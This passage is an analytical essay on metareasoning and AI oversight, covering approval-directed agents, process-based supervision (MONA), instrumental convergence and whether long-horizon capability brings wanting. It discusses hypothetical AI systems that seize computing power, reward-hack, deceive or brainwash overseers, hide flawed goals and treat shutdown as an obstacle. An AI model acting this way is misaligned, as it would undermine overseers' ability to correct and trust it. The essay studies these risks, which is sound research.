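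Shortcuts do not remove the difficulty in general. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that has until morning to plan delivery routes in three cities and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours it can save 4, but only by spending them all on the third city. They proved that dividing time in this way is NP-complete, like many packing and scheduling problems for which decades of research have found no fast exact method. The problem would be easy if each extra hour spent on a city saved less than the one before. Set-up phases, where early hours save little but make larger savings possible later, therefore make the allocation hard, and they also lead one-step controllers to choose badly. Another problem they study, choosing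 which option to evaluate first, is NP-hard even when evaluating an option takes a single step with two possible outcomes.

Deciding what to compute also takes computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. They propose looking for the best program a given machine could run, rather than the best computation at each moment. That program might do very little reasoning about its own reasoning.

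So even under the theory that defines thoughts by their results, a practical solver can't choose them by calculating those results in full. Callaway and colleagues had a program learn to estimate the benefit of a computation instead. The true benefit normally lies between the benefit of answering right after the computation and the benefit of knowing everything, both of which are fairly easy to estimate. The program learned from practice how much weight to give each. In one test, it had to make a yes-or-no prediction after gathering up to 29 pieces of evidence, each carrying a penalty. It scored at most about 5% below the optimum and, on average, 20% above the one-step controller.

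The same method would work for the solver with the conjecture. The benefit of answering after the first step is 0, and the benefit of perfect information is 0.2. If the learned formula gives perfect information a weight above a quarter and subtracts the penalty for one step, it assigns the first step a positive value. Such a controller never plans the sequence of steps ahead, but it still uses the values of the answers.

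### Continuing without looking ahead

Other controllers can take both steps with even less foresight. For example, a controller that has learned the rule "finish any lemma you start" will take both steps if the solver has written the conjecture down as a lemma. It achieves the same expected 0.7, although the rule contains no probabilities or values.

Another is a one-step controller that receives a rating of +0.1 for the first step from an outside rater. It adds this to its own estimate of −0.05, gets +0.05 and takes the step. It then needs no help, because it calculates that the second step is worth 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.15. Any rating above 0.05 would have had the same effect. But if the rater gave +0.1 to every step, the controller would never stop.

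When the stakes change, these controllers behave differently from one that looks ahead. Suppose the bold answer is worth only 0.65 when the conjecture is true. Settling the conjecture would then raise the solver's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.625, a gain of only 0.025, less than the 0.1 deducted for settling it.

| Controller | Bold answer worth 1 | Bold answer worth 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | Stops at once: 0.60 | Stops at once: 0.60 |
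| Two-step | Takes both steps: 0.70 | Stops at once: 0.60 |
| "Finish any lemma you start" | Takes both steps: 0.70 | Takes both steps: 0.525 |
| One-step, with +0.1 for the first step | Takes both steps: 0.70 | Takes the first step only: 0.55 |

After the change, the rule and the rating both waste effort until somebody revises them. How much this matters depends on how often the stakes change, and in some problems the stakes hardly need to be considered at all. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a result by Hammar and colleagues about models that repeatedly revise their own answers. Hammar and colleagues treated when to stop as a decision problem and obtained a threshold that stays the same however many rounds remain.

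### When thinking stops being worth anything

Once the solver has determined whether the conjecture is true, another step of thought cannot change its answer. The formula still subtracts 0.05 for the step, so the step's value is −0.05 however far ahead the controller looks. This subtraction gives the solver a reason to stop, which an aim of pure accuracy would not. Nothing in the formula favours thinking for its own sake. A designer could add a reward for interesting thoughts, but that would be an additional value that does not follow from good control.

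Under the formula, however, obtaining more computing power can have value. Suppose it would reduce the amount subtracted for each step from 0.05 to 0.01. Settling the conjecture would then yield 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78 instead of 0.70. Obtaining the power is therefore worth up to 0.08 to the solver, even though the solver values only a good answer.

That conclusion depends on which controller the solver has. The extra power reduces the resources each step uses, but a one-step controller would refuse the first step with or without it, so the power is worth nothing to that controller. A solver that finishes its lemmas by rule would do better with the extra power, but its rule gives it no reason to acquire any. For the two-step controller, the power loses its value as soon as the conjecture is settled, unless other questions are waiting. If that controller took into account a hundred similar questions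 still to come, the power would be worth up to 8 to it.

The solver must also have the option. It lacks that option in the models of Hay, Callaway and their colleagues, where computations affect nothing outside the solver and each carries a fixed penalty. Thinking and acting are harder to separate in AI systems that operate real software. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies metareasoning to agents that work through a computer's screen and menus. It notes that getting an observation may require acting on the software, and that one tool may both return information and carry out actions. A controller that weighs computations, observations and tool calls by their contribution to the task is already choosing between thoughts and actions on a single scale.

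### Metareasoning in language models

Developers have strong practical reasons to apply this theory because reasoning models are expensive to run and often think too long. They have put the calculation of value in several places.

One place to weigh the benefit of more thinking against its length is the training reward. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, scored each chain of thought by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. The model wrote four chains for each question, and they then trained it on those that scored above that question's average. After five rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used 146 tokens (word fragments) per answer with 63.5% accuracy, compared with 215 tokens and 61.9% for a similar method that rewarded only correctness. It also learned to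 write less on easy questions. Computing the score requires the correct answer, which the model does not have when people use it, so the weighing took place in training, as it did for the networks that learn when to stop computing.

*DeepJEPA* (2026) makes a similar substitution. It describes a network that predicts the effects of an agent's actions and can refine each prediction up to four times. The paper defines the value of a refinement by how much it would help the agent's task, but it trains the component that decides whether to refine again on a simpler quantity, the drop in prediction error after each refinement. That error can be measured only during training, when the true outcome is available. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict roughly how much reasoning a problem will need and whether it is worth attempting, then uses reinforcement learning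 to improve the model's choices under a fixed budget.

Other researchers control the reasoning model from outside, without changing it. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning and adds a separate controller that reassesses the value of continuing as the work unfolds. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, use a controller for long tasks. In their motivating example, which resembles the mathematician's second week, an agent has a promising proof with one unverified lemma and can try to prove the lemma, have the main argument checked, or drop the approach. The controller first updates its notes on what the work has established. It then lists possible next steps without access to the remaining budget, so that it doesn't leave out steps that would use a lot of it. Next it judges which step is worth the budget it would use, and finally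 it sends workers the chosen task with only the earlier results they need.

With GPT-5.5, this system passed 71.5% of tests on a benchmark where agents reconstruct programs, while a simpler controller with the same workers and budget passed 63.7%. Gains averaged about four points across all the benchmarks, and the extra deliberation could worsen results when budgets were small. The comparison does not show that judging value explicitly caused the gains, since the better system also had shorter notes and used its memory differently. A language model makes this judgement qualitatively by following written instructions, without computing the formula.

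Left to themselves, some capable reasoners give little weight to value when dividing their effort. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams of five, ten or twenty questions, with points marked on each question and one token budget for the whole exam. The models could skip questions or take them in any order, but they mostly worked from top to bottom. In the twenty-question exams, later questions got much less effort (the correlation between position and effort was −0.48). The correlation between points and effort was only 0.11, and it was close to zero in the shorter exams. One DeepSeek model did serious work on 4.5 questions out of ten and 4.7 out of twenty. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but they still did not favour the questions worth more points.

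These were mostly small models, and stronger ones may do better. They could reason through hard problems, but what they thought about was barely influenced by the exact value the prompt gave for each answer. Reasoning well and choosing what to reason about are therefore separate skills, though the argument for outcome-seeking drives tends to combine them. The models' habit of taking questions in order was probably good enough for most of their training. It lost them points here, so the experiment does not show that habits can provide *good* control when the stakes vary.

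### Where the value is represented

In all this work, control is judged by the standard of some valued result. Without the 0.6 and the 1, nobody could say whether the solver should take the first step. This part of the argument about fruitful thoughts is true almost by definition.

The theory leaves open who must hold the standard. Russell and Subramanian treat the function that scores results as "external to the agent and its environment", part of the problem that a designer has to solve. They write that some agents may contain a representation of it, but none has to. Their example is a machine that must read the address on a letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program for their simple machine runs the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. Somebody has to compare the procedures by their results, but can do so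 before the first letter arrives, and the machine needs no record of the comparison.

A task can also come with its own standard. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, wrote out two psychological theories of self-monitoring as algorithms for language models but did not test them. In one, the algorithm takes the goal as an input along with the task and loops until a check finds that the goal has been met. A two-step controller could receive its values in the same way. Its formula is the same whether those values persist after the question is answered, as an outcome-seeking drive would, or disappear.

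A good solver therefore need not pick its thoughts by the results it expects. Its choices have to fit the value of some result, but training, a designer or an outside controller can do the fitting. People can do it in advance for sorting mail or planning routes. In two weeks of research, however, the value of each step depends on what earlier steps found, so someone or something has to keep revising the estimates. An outside rater could do this, but to give +0.1 to a step that reveals nothing by itself, the rater must have some way of telling that the step will lead to a useful result.

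## Whether each thought can be chosen because it would be approved

An outside rater can supply foresight that a solver lacks, but nobody can rate every thought a system has in two weeks. In 2014, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that the system predict the ratings instead. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh, after considering it at length, would rate each available action, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

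Unlike a goal-directed system, which chooses actions that lead to the outcome it wants, Arthur chooses them only by what Hugh would think of them. Hugh may care a great deal about outcomes, and Christiano recommends that he rate actions higher when he expects better consequences. In the two-step conjecture example, Hugh could see that restating the conjecture prepares it for a test, and rate that step above answering immediately. Arthur would take the step because of the rating, without needing to want the conjecture settled.

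Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake as well as which action is best. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while believing that Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0.9 for a detour and −1,000 for crossing a bridge that collapses, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur takes the detour. An overseer who rates thoughts must also account for the stakes, since a line of inquiry that will probably fail may still be worth trying if success would be valuable enough.

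Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable, because an action has to look good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves would win. Christiano nevertheless thinks the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so they can be the ones he would give after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers. He can also rate small decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move. Billions of these decisions, each as good as Hugh could make it after long thought, might produce a far better player than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh rate the actions of a more capable successor.

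### Approval inside the thinking

Christiano raises an objection to his own proposal. Arthur has to think to predict Hugh, and it might perform a calculation because it expects the result to improve its prediction. In that case, Arthur would still have goals internally.

Christiano answers that approval can govern the internal decisions too. Arthur can perform the calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly. If the mathematician worked this way, she would start looking for a counterexample on day six because her overseer would approve of doing so then. Christiano argues that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly will lead to overall behaviour he approves of, just as steps that each maximise some quantity lead to behaviour that maximises it.

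He thinks the result might even be better than a system that maximises Hugh's approval. Hugh will overrate some actions because he misunderstands them, and a system searching for the highest possible rating might find and take those actions. A system whose search also consists of approved steps would not try to exploit Hugh's errors, because he would not approve of searching for them.

This answer seems to start a regress. Arthur must do a second calculation to decide whether Hugh would approve of the first, and the second would need Hugh's approval too. Christiano replies that approval stops making sense for the lowest-level steps, such as when a program moves a number between storage slots in the processor because that is the next instruction. Goal-directed systems have the same limit. A programmer may have written the instruction because she thought it would serve the system's goal, but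 the machine executes it without any belief about the goal. A system can likewise follow a simple learned rule without considering why anybody chose it. Christiano suspects that in many cases, perhaps most, the same rules would suit both approval-directed and goal-directed systems.

The reply shows that approval-direction is no less coherent than goal-direction, but it leaves open how small a step of thinking approval should guide. Christiano describes a function he wrote that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, or to ask him when it was unsure. Such a model would control a piece of thinking in fine detail without predicting any results. Labels may be scarce for harder decisions, because there is much more data about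 what leads to what than about what a particular person approves of.

Christiano said that probably the most important follow-up question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent system of this kind without introducing goals inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In the original essay, he was pessimistic about one route, in which developers search through many possible systems and keep those that behave well, because they would have little control over how the chosen system worked inside. He later decided that this route could probably produce approval-directed systems too. The question has become more pressing because developers now train language models without specifying how the models should think.

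### Where the foresight goes

The conjecture example can show how much difference approval makes. Suppose Hugh rates each option by its true value, taking all later steps into account. Arthur picks the higher-rated option each time and so takes both steps, as the two-step controller does.

Subtracting Hugh's rating for the best option after the first step (0.75) from the rating for the first step itself (0.70) gives −0.05, the original penalty for that step. The same subtraction turns any set of ratings into a set of rewards for which the highest-rated actions make up the best long-term plan. Choosing one step at a time therefore does not by itself make a system's behaviour short-sighted, because that depends on what the ratings contain.

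Hugh has to look ahead in this example, and Arthur has to reproduce that reasoning. To predict that Hugh will give the first step 0.70, Arthur may have to work out that the second step would settle the conjecture. Taylor's worry about predicting a person who thinks for two weeks therefore still applies, though less strongly. Arthur only needs to predict what Hugh would think of one step after a few hours, but in the middle of a long proof that opinion may depend on a lot of mathematics. Like the householder who works out a burglar's route, Arthur could use Hugh's standard of success without adopting it. Approval might then remove the need for an outcome-seeking drive, but Arthur would still have to plan.

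Myopic training rewards each step without regard to the rewards of later steps, but it can still produce a system that thinks further ahead. If overseers rate each step by its consequences, a system that can predict those consequences will score better.

### Careless overseers and mistaken ratings

Christiano expects mistakes in an approval-directed system to be mild. Suppose Hugh, the human whose approval guides the agent Arthur, feels apathetic and rates proposals only superficially. Arthur would then behave listlessly, doing whatever an apathetic Hugh would accept, and Hugh would soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because people who discovered it would change the goal. Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh would rate concealment highly. If Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence goes to waste.

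A familiar failure of ordinary reinforcement learning helps explain his optimism. A program trained to play a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Its designers had rewarded points without foreseeing this strategy. A person rating each steering move would have disapproved as soon as the circling began.

But an overseer's errors are not always independent. If the mathematician's overseer wrongly believes that induction will work, he will approve of every step she takes towards an inductive proof, and she will waste the whole fortnight. That is a mild failure. It would be more serious if he approved of every step in a harmless-looking series because he didn't realise that it led to harm. Christiano's expectation holds best where a bad plan contains at least one step that looks bad to the overseer.

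It also assumes that Arthur predicts Hugh correctly in unfamiliar situations. In a comment on a related Arbital essay, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky objected to his optimism about robustness, and specifically about how a system would generalise when learning to predict a person. Such a system might match Hugh's ratings on every training case and still have learned something other than what Hugh approves of. Goal-directed systems face the same risk, so it is a stronger argument against the claim that errors will be mild than for giving a system goals.

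### A worker that cares only how the next step looks

Others have doubted that such a system could accomplish much. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, examined a version he learned from Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI and who credited this idea mainly to Christiano. The AI thinks for a limited period, cut off from the internet and from people, and then proposes a step for a person or a simple program to carry out. Occasionally, before the step is carried out, overseers judge how good the proposal looks and train the AI on that judgement. The training changes only how the AI thinks between one proposal and the next, so it can never reward an action for its results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed and tested a training method along these lines.

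Byrnes imagines being a worker whom this training had shaped perfectly. The worker cares only how its next proposal would look to an overseer, and the proposal's effects matter to it only so far as the overseer would foresee them. An ordinary employee who does not care whether a project succeeds still has some interest in what happens later, because she will see her manager next week and the people she emails may reply, but this worker has no such interest.

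Suppose the worker is designing an airplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be an excellent question, but to know that, the overseer would have to understand the state of the design and a good deal of metallurgy and aerospace engineering. The worker has built up this understanding over the whole project, and the overseer has not. Byrnes expects such a project to go much worse than if the overseer had done it alone, unless each audit repeats a large part of the work so far.

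Byrnes argues that because the worker does not care about the airplane, the overseer must be able to pick the useful proposal out of a thousand or a million that look similar. Confirming that the bolt question is reasonable is not enough. Suppose one proposal in a thousand would advance the design, and the overseer rejects 99% of the others. About ten useless proposals would still look as good as the useful one. If only one in a million were useful, about 10,000 would. A worker that was indifferent among well-rated proposals would have little chance of choosing the useful one.

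Steps taken to gain information are especially hard to rate. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI is designing a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It reports that it is unsure how to calculate a legal safety limit and proposes buying the official standard for $225. The value of the purchase depends on what the AI already knows. It might know the answer and be proposing the purchase because it has learned that such proposals get good ratings. The overseers can check whether they would be unsure themselves, but this doesn't reliably tell them what the AI knows. They can therefore train it to ask questions that seem useful to them, but these may not be the questions that would resolve its confusion. The mathematician faces a similar difficulty whenever she wants to work through a strange example because something about it puzzles her.

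A step may also be good for reasons that no overseer understands. Byrnes's example is move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo. Some expert players said that their teachers would have punished them for such moves. Training that rewarded only wins could reinforce the move anyway, but training on approval would have discouraged it unless the overseers had found its merits through long analysis.

Byrnes concludes that this kind of AI might lose so much capability that it could not do anything significant. But he was thinking of future systems that learn somewhat as human brains do, and he warned that his objections might not apply to language models. That limit matters for the calculation about the bolts, because a language model's choice among proposals that look equally good to an overseer need not be random. The model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who cared whether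 their designs worked, and it might propose the useful question out of a habit it acquired from engineers. The good judgement would then have come from elsewhere, with the overseer's approval supplementing it.

### How much thinking goes unrated

Christiano and Byrnes were considering steps of very different sizes. Christiano's defence against internal goals requires approval to govern decisions within the thinking, down to simple rules. In the version Byrnes examined, an AI could think unseen for five hours and then propose an email, and the overseers would rate only the email. Byrnes had first assumed that the method limited this hidden thinking, and he notes that Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, may have had such a limit in mind. Karnofsky's version did not include one.

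Over five hours, a system makes many choices about what to think next. The rating depends on the email, so training strengthens the choices that tended to produce well-rated emails. For those choices, this is outcome-based training, with the proposal as the outcome. It might instil good search habits, but it might also instil an aim within thinking, so that the system chose thoughts because it expected them to lead to a good proposal. Byrnes expects a capable system to learn to plan this way. The audits would not discourage such an aim, because a system that had it would write good proposals.

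Short steps leave much less room for outcome-seeking. If overseers rate each decision to try a lemma or drop it, the system gains nothing in training by preferring a thought they would mark down, even if the thought would prove useful an hour later. It could still carry an aim from one step to the next, but the ratings would reinforce that aim only where it led to thoughts the overseers approved of. Byrnes worries less about dangerous plans when there is little hidden thinking between ratings, but he also doubts that such a system could figure out much. He describes a range from a single pass through the small language model GPT-2 to an hour of brainstorming with a large scratchpad, and says he does not know where in that range his concern begins.

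Reasoning models could be at either end of this range, depending on what is rated. They do only a limited amount of hidden computation between one written word and the next, so overseers who rated every line would be rating very short steps. If developers score only the final answer, the chain of thought is unrated, so its steps aren't chosen by approval even though anyone can read them.

Rating short steps is expensive, which pushes developers towards longer ones. Over a fortnight of eight-hour days, or 112 hours of work, an overseer who rated a proposal every five hours would rate about 22, while one who rated a decision every minute would rate 6,720. Overseers can rate a sample and train a model to predict the rest, as Christiano intended, but the model then has to understand the work well enough to rate the decisions nobody checked.

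### Pride as an overseer in the mind

In 2026 Byrnes returned to the idea of approval and was more sympathetic to it. He still rejected Christiano's proposed method for building such systems, in which each AI helps people oversee a slightly better one, because he did not expect it to produce very powerful AI. But he thought the idea might be viable without that method, and he took human pride as evidence that a capable mind can work partly in this way.

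He built on a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An AI that tries to get the highest output from a scoring program may rewrite the program. But if it judges its plans with the current program, a plan to rewrite the program will score badly, because the rewrite would achieve nothing that earns a high score under the current program. An AI that tries to win a person's approval may likewise deceive or brainwash the person. But if it judges its plans by what the person thinks of them now, before any manipulation, it will reject the plan to brainwash them.

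Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in his honesty partly because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the idea repels him. Imagining Hugh's reaction affects how Alex evaluates the plan before he acts, whether or not Hugh would ever find out. Byrnes attributes the feeling to an innate drive that rewards people when they imagine others approving of them. The drive is his hypothesis, but the behaviour it would explain is common.

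The mathematician may recheck a tedious case in her proof out of this kind of pride, because she thinks of herself as careful, even though her co-author would never notice a gap. Her pride affects how she thinks, but it doesn't determine which lemma she tries. Byrnes remarks that a physicist might be guided by the imagined approval of a cartoon character who could not evaluate a single idea in string theory. That physicist still needs another way to choose among ideas, which in people usually includes wanting to understand the physics. Pride therefore shows that approval can restrain a mind that seeks results, but it is weak evidence that approval could replace the seeking. This restraint can also fail, since Alex may still deceive Hugh if his other reasons are strong enough.

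Demski had also pointed out two practical difficulties, which Byrnes repeats. The overseer inside the AI would have to be a learned imitation, because a mind considers too many plans for a real person to judge, and the imitation's judgments might differ from the person's. And if the AI were inventing a new technology, it would have plans that the imitated person could not understand. Byrnes offered no solution and said he did not know whether the analogy with pride led to a safe design. In the discussion, a reader asked what would correct an imagined overseer whose approval drifted away from what was actually good, whereas a real overseer at least sees some of the consequences.

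### What approval costs on different problems

How much capability developers give up by relying on approval depends on whether steps are easier to rate than results are to check. They give up little when the merit of a step is obvious once someone has taken it. For example, an overseer can approve of abandoning a lemma after seeing a counterexample, even without knowing the project well. They also give up little when results arrive too late to train on. If a government wants advice whose effects will take fifty years to appear, somebody has to judge the advice by predicting its consequences, whichever method the developers use.

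Approval-based training falls furthest behind results-based training where results are easy to check but good steps are hard to recognise, as in Go and theorem-proving. A proof checker can verify a proof that took two weeks to find without any information about why the solver chose its path. Training on results can therefore reinforce choices whose value nobody could have explained beforehand, while approval can reinforce only the choices that an overseer recognises as good. Hard mathematics, where this disadvantage is greatest, also provides the best examples for the argument that outcome-seeking drives are needed.

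Engineering projects like the airplane fall between these extremes. Good notes can give an overseer much of the context, and the worker can explain why it wants to know about the steel. This makes audits easier, but it also lets the worker make weak proposals sound convincing. Byrnes agreed with Karnofsky that learning to do this would not lead an AI to escape human control. Even so, learning to make weak proposals sound convincing would make the ratings a worse guide to which steps help.

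Letting overseers see how each step turned out before they rate it would recover some of the lost capability, and Christiano lists hindsight among the resources that Hugh could have. The overseers could, for example, wait for the supplier's reply before rating the question about the bolts. But these ratings would reward the worker for affecting what happens after the step, including what the overseers see and believe when they rate it. The more the ratings use hindsight, the closer the training comes to rewarding results.

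Professors can supervise advanced students whose work they could not do themselves, partly because a good student wants her project to succeed and notices problems that her professor has no chance of seeing. Her success therefore does not show that approval would be enough without that desire, or that Byrnes overstates the loss. Supervision has the largest gaps when she starts on an original idea, before she has a lemma or a calculation to show anyone.

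## Whether an aim within thinking stays there

Suppose that hard problems do require an aim within thinking, so that any system able to do the mathematician's two weeks of work aims to find her proof. That system might still care about nothing else. It would drop lemmas that led nowhere, and once it had the proof, it would not care whether anyone gave it another problem. AI safety researchers have described three ways its aims could spread. The system may work out that computers and time would help it, training may happen to produce a planner that plans about everything, or practice at thinking well may build skills and preferences that extend beyond the problem.

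### Computers, time and information

A solver looking for a proof could benefit from a faster computer, an unpublished paper, or a guarantee that nobody will turn it off before it finishes. These would help with almost any other aim too. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes lists money, influence and computing power as useful to an agent whatever it wants, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The solver with the two-step conjecture valued only a good answer, but it still stood to gain up to 0.08 from extra computing power.

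Part of this argument is deductive. Suppose a solver chooses whatever it expects to produce the proof, has identified a way to get a faster computer, expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, and has no other reason against it. Then it will get the computer, because that is what choosing by results means. Whether a particular solver meets these conditions is an empirical question, and some, such as chess programs, do not.

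Whether a solver has reason to acquire resources also depends on the length of its task. Suppose it has 20 hours of work left and could spend 16 hours obtaining a cluster that runs four times as fast. It would then finish after 21 hours instead of 20, so it has no reason to get the cluster. With 200 hours of work left, getting the cluster would let it finish in 66. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more generally that short-term aims give an AI less reason to seek power, because there is no time for the power to become useful. This argument is much less reassuring for tasks that take two weeks than for tasks that take an hour.

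Even in the longer case, the solver's reason for wanting the cluster disappears once the proof is done. Instrumental reasoning alone therefore produces wants about the outside world that end with the task. Acting on them could still cause harm in the meantime, for instance if the cluster belonged to a hospital.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can rely on aims that end with the task. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI that does its job and then stops. They observe that many people who seem lazy compete energetically for resources in a board game, and suggest that these people only lack easy opportunities elsewhere. But the example also fits the view that aims can end with the task, since people who try to acquire everything in a game rarely keep doing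 so after it ends. Yudkowsky and Soares add that when AIs have acted lazily, companies have retrained them to push harder. This is a reason to expect persistence during a task, but companies have much less reason to reward persistence after it.

One could test the instrumental argument by giving a solver with a week of work left an easy way to take computing power that nobody had offered it. If strong solvers kept ignoring the opportunity, even though they could explain how the extra computing power would help, then either they do not choose all their steps by results or they have some stronger reason not to take it.

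### A planner that plans about everything

In her 2023 argument about consequentialism, Taylor also asked what a solver that plans its thoughts would care about. She was fairly confident that hard problems call for planning, but less confident about what follows. A system that faces many kinds of problem benefits from general methods. It also benefits from knowing where its problems come from, because this helps it predict what a correct answer looks like and divide up its limited thinking. Such a system would contain both a general planner and a model of the world, and the planner might work on the world as well as on the problems.

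In the discussion that followed, she imagined a search through ways of connecting ready-made parts, including a planner and a model of the world. The search might easily find an arrangement in which the planner works on everything, because that could be simpler than confining it to the problem. Her example is an AI mathematician that comes to pursue "empowerment", roughly the ability to bring about many different outcomes, or an aesthetic taste generalised from mathematics. Taylor accepted that the mathematician would probably solve its problems less well than a system that cared only about solving them. But its trainers might not notice anything wrong, because many long-term goals give a system reason to solve its problems obediently for now.

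These steps are guesses about what training finds, and Taylor called them speculative. She thought the danger was probably smaller for neural networks, because training so strongly favors whatever improves their performance. She also noted that solving a well-specified problem, such as a mathematical proof, may not require knowing who set it. This is less reassuring for language models, which learn a great deal about the world from text before anyone trains them to prove theorems.

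The argument also assumes that confining a planner takes extra mechanisms. A sorting program can sort any list, but it sorts only the lists it is given. A planner could likewise plan for any goal it is given and do nothing until it receives one. Such a planner would be as general as one that works on everything, and it may be just as simple.

A commenter on Taylor's essay objected that a system can choose its thoughts partly for their consequences in the world without being dangerous. The mathematician does this when she remembers that her co-author is on a plane and checks a case herself instead of phoning him. She takes the world into account without trying to change it. Taylor answered that how much of the world a system optimises depends on its task. By that standard, exploring space is more worrying than proving theorems because it requires trade-offs across a large part of the world.

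Developers could test her guess by training several solvers under different amounts of pressure to be simple, for example by varying network size. The guess would lose support if the simpler solvers were no more likely than the others to pursue anything outside their problems.

### What good brainstorming teaches

The overseers in Byrnes's airplane project rate only the AI's proposals, so training rewards whatever hidden thinking leads to good ones. The AI will do better if it breaks its problem into subgoals, looks ahead, and invents new ways of brainstorming, which nobody else has to understand. It will also do better if it works out how the overseers judge proposals, and if it notices what confuses it and thinks harder about that.

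An AI with these skills has most of what it needs to carry out long-term plans in the world, but the skills do not give it a goal. Byrnes expects that it would probably also develop preferences about the future. Overseers rate a proposal partly by the consequences they expect, so an AI that can predict consequences will be better at predicting ratings. Good consequences and high ratings then tend to go together in its experience, and training may lead it to want both. Its question to the bolt supplier would not show whether it wanted only a high rating or also a safe airplane, because it would send the same question in either case.

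Byrnes concedes that if an AI gives up reward now for something later, training will discourage it from doing so again. But as long as the wish for good consequences doesn't conflict with the wish for good ratings, training strengthens both. He also suspects that when several ways of valuing things fit the AI's past rewards equally well, the AI tends to keep the one it happens to find first. The two wishes might then first conflict in a situation unlike anything in training, where a capable planner might succeed at its first attempt, before anyone could correct it.

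If a solver used a tenth of its thinking on a private project during training, it would have less left for its problems and would solve fewer of them, so training would tend to eliminate the habit. Training would not put the same pressure on an aim that doesn't reduce the solver's performance, either because the aim calls for the same steps as the task or because it never becomes active during training.

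Better brainstorming almost certainly earns better ratings, provided the overseers can recognise a better proposal. Byrnes was guessing when he said that preferences about the future will form alongside this skill, and his guess was about systems that learn somewhat as he thinks human brains do. He was more optimistic about an AI that learned almost entirely by imitating human writing, with very little reinforcement learning. He mostly accepted that such an AI would plan only for typical human goals, by typical human means, though he doubted that it could become powerful enough to transform the world. Reasoning models learn first from human writing and then from a good deal of reinforcement learning, so neither of his expectations applies to them directly.

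It would be evidence against his guess if an AI knew that a lower-rated proposal would produce a better airplane but still made the higher-rated proposal every time, even in settings very different from its training.

### Long tasks and wanting

Soares argued more directly that the ability to do long tasks comes with wanting things. In 2023, AI systems were poor at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and he claimed that these were "more-or-less the same fact" in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. He used "wanting" for any behaviour that reaches the same outcome despite obstacles. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever mechanism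 was inside it.

Long projects in the world keep running into surprises. A system that switched to a new target after each surprise would rarely reach its original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to its target. Soares admitted that this is almost a tautology, but he added two substantive claims. The first is that the target is unlikely to be exactly what the trainers intended, just as humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction, came to want good meals and admiring friends and later invented birth control. The second is that a system good at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

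Soares's definition does not by itself support the claim about shutdown, because a system can be robust against some obstacles and not others. He counts a chess program as wanting checkmate in the behavioural sense, since it wins however its opponent moves, but the program does nothing to prevent the opponent from closing the laptop. A theorem-prover might similarly recover from every failed lemma for two weeks and still stop at once when asked to.

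Christiano replied that Soares had overstated the link. A system may be good at saying which action would produce the most of some quantity X without wanting X. If it is equally good at finding ways to get Y when someone asks about Y instead, it has a skill at working out what leads to what, and its user decides what to use the skill for. According to Christiano, arguments that AI is dangerous rely on wants that people can neither control nor test, but Soares's definition covers wants that a user can change by typing a different request. He also thought one of Soares's examples of a long task, writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, could be fairly simple, since the writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and plant hints along the way.

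Christiano does expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it, and he does not think the length of the tasks matters much. An experiment could therefore help decide between the two views. Developers could train one model on long tasks of a single kind and another on short tasks of many kinds, then see which more often pursues something nobody asked for. The result would count against Soares if it was the model trained on short tasks, and against Christiano if it was the other.

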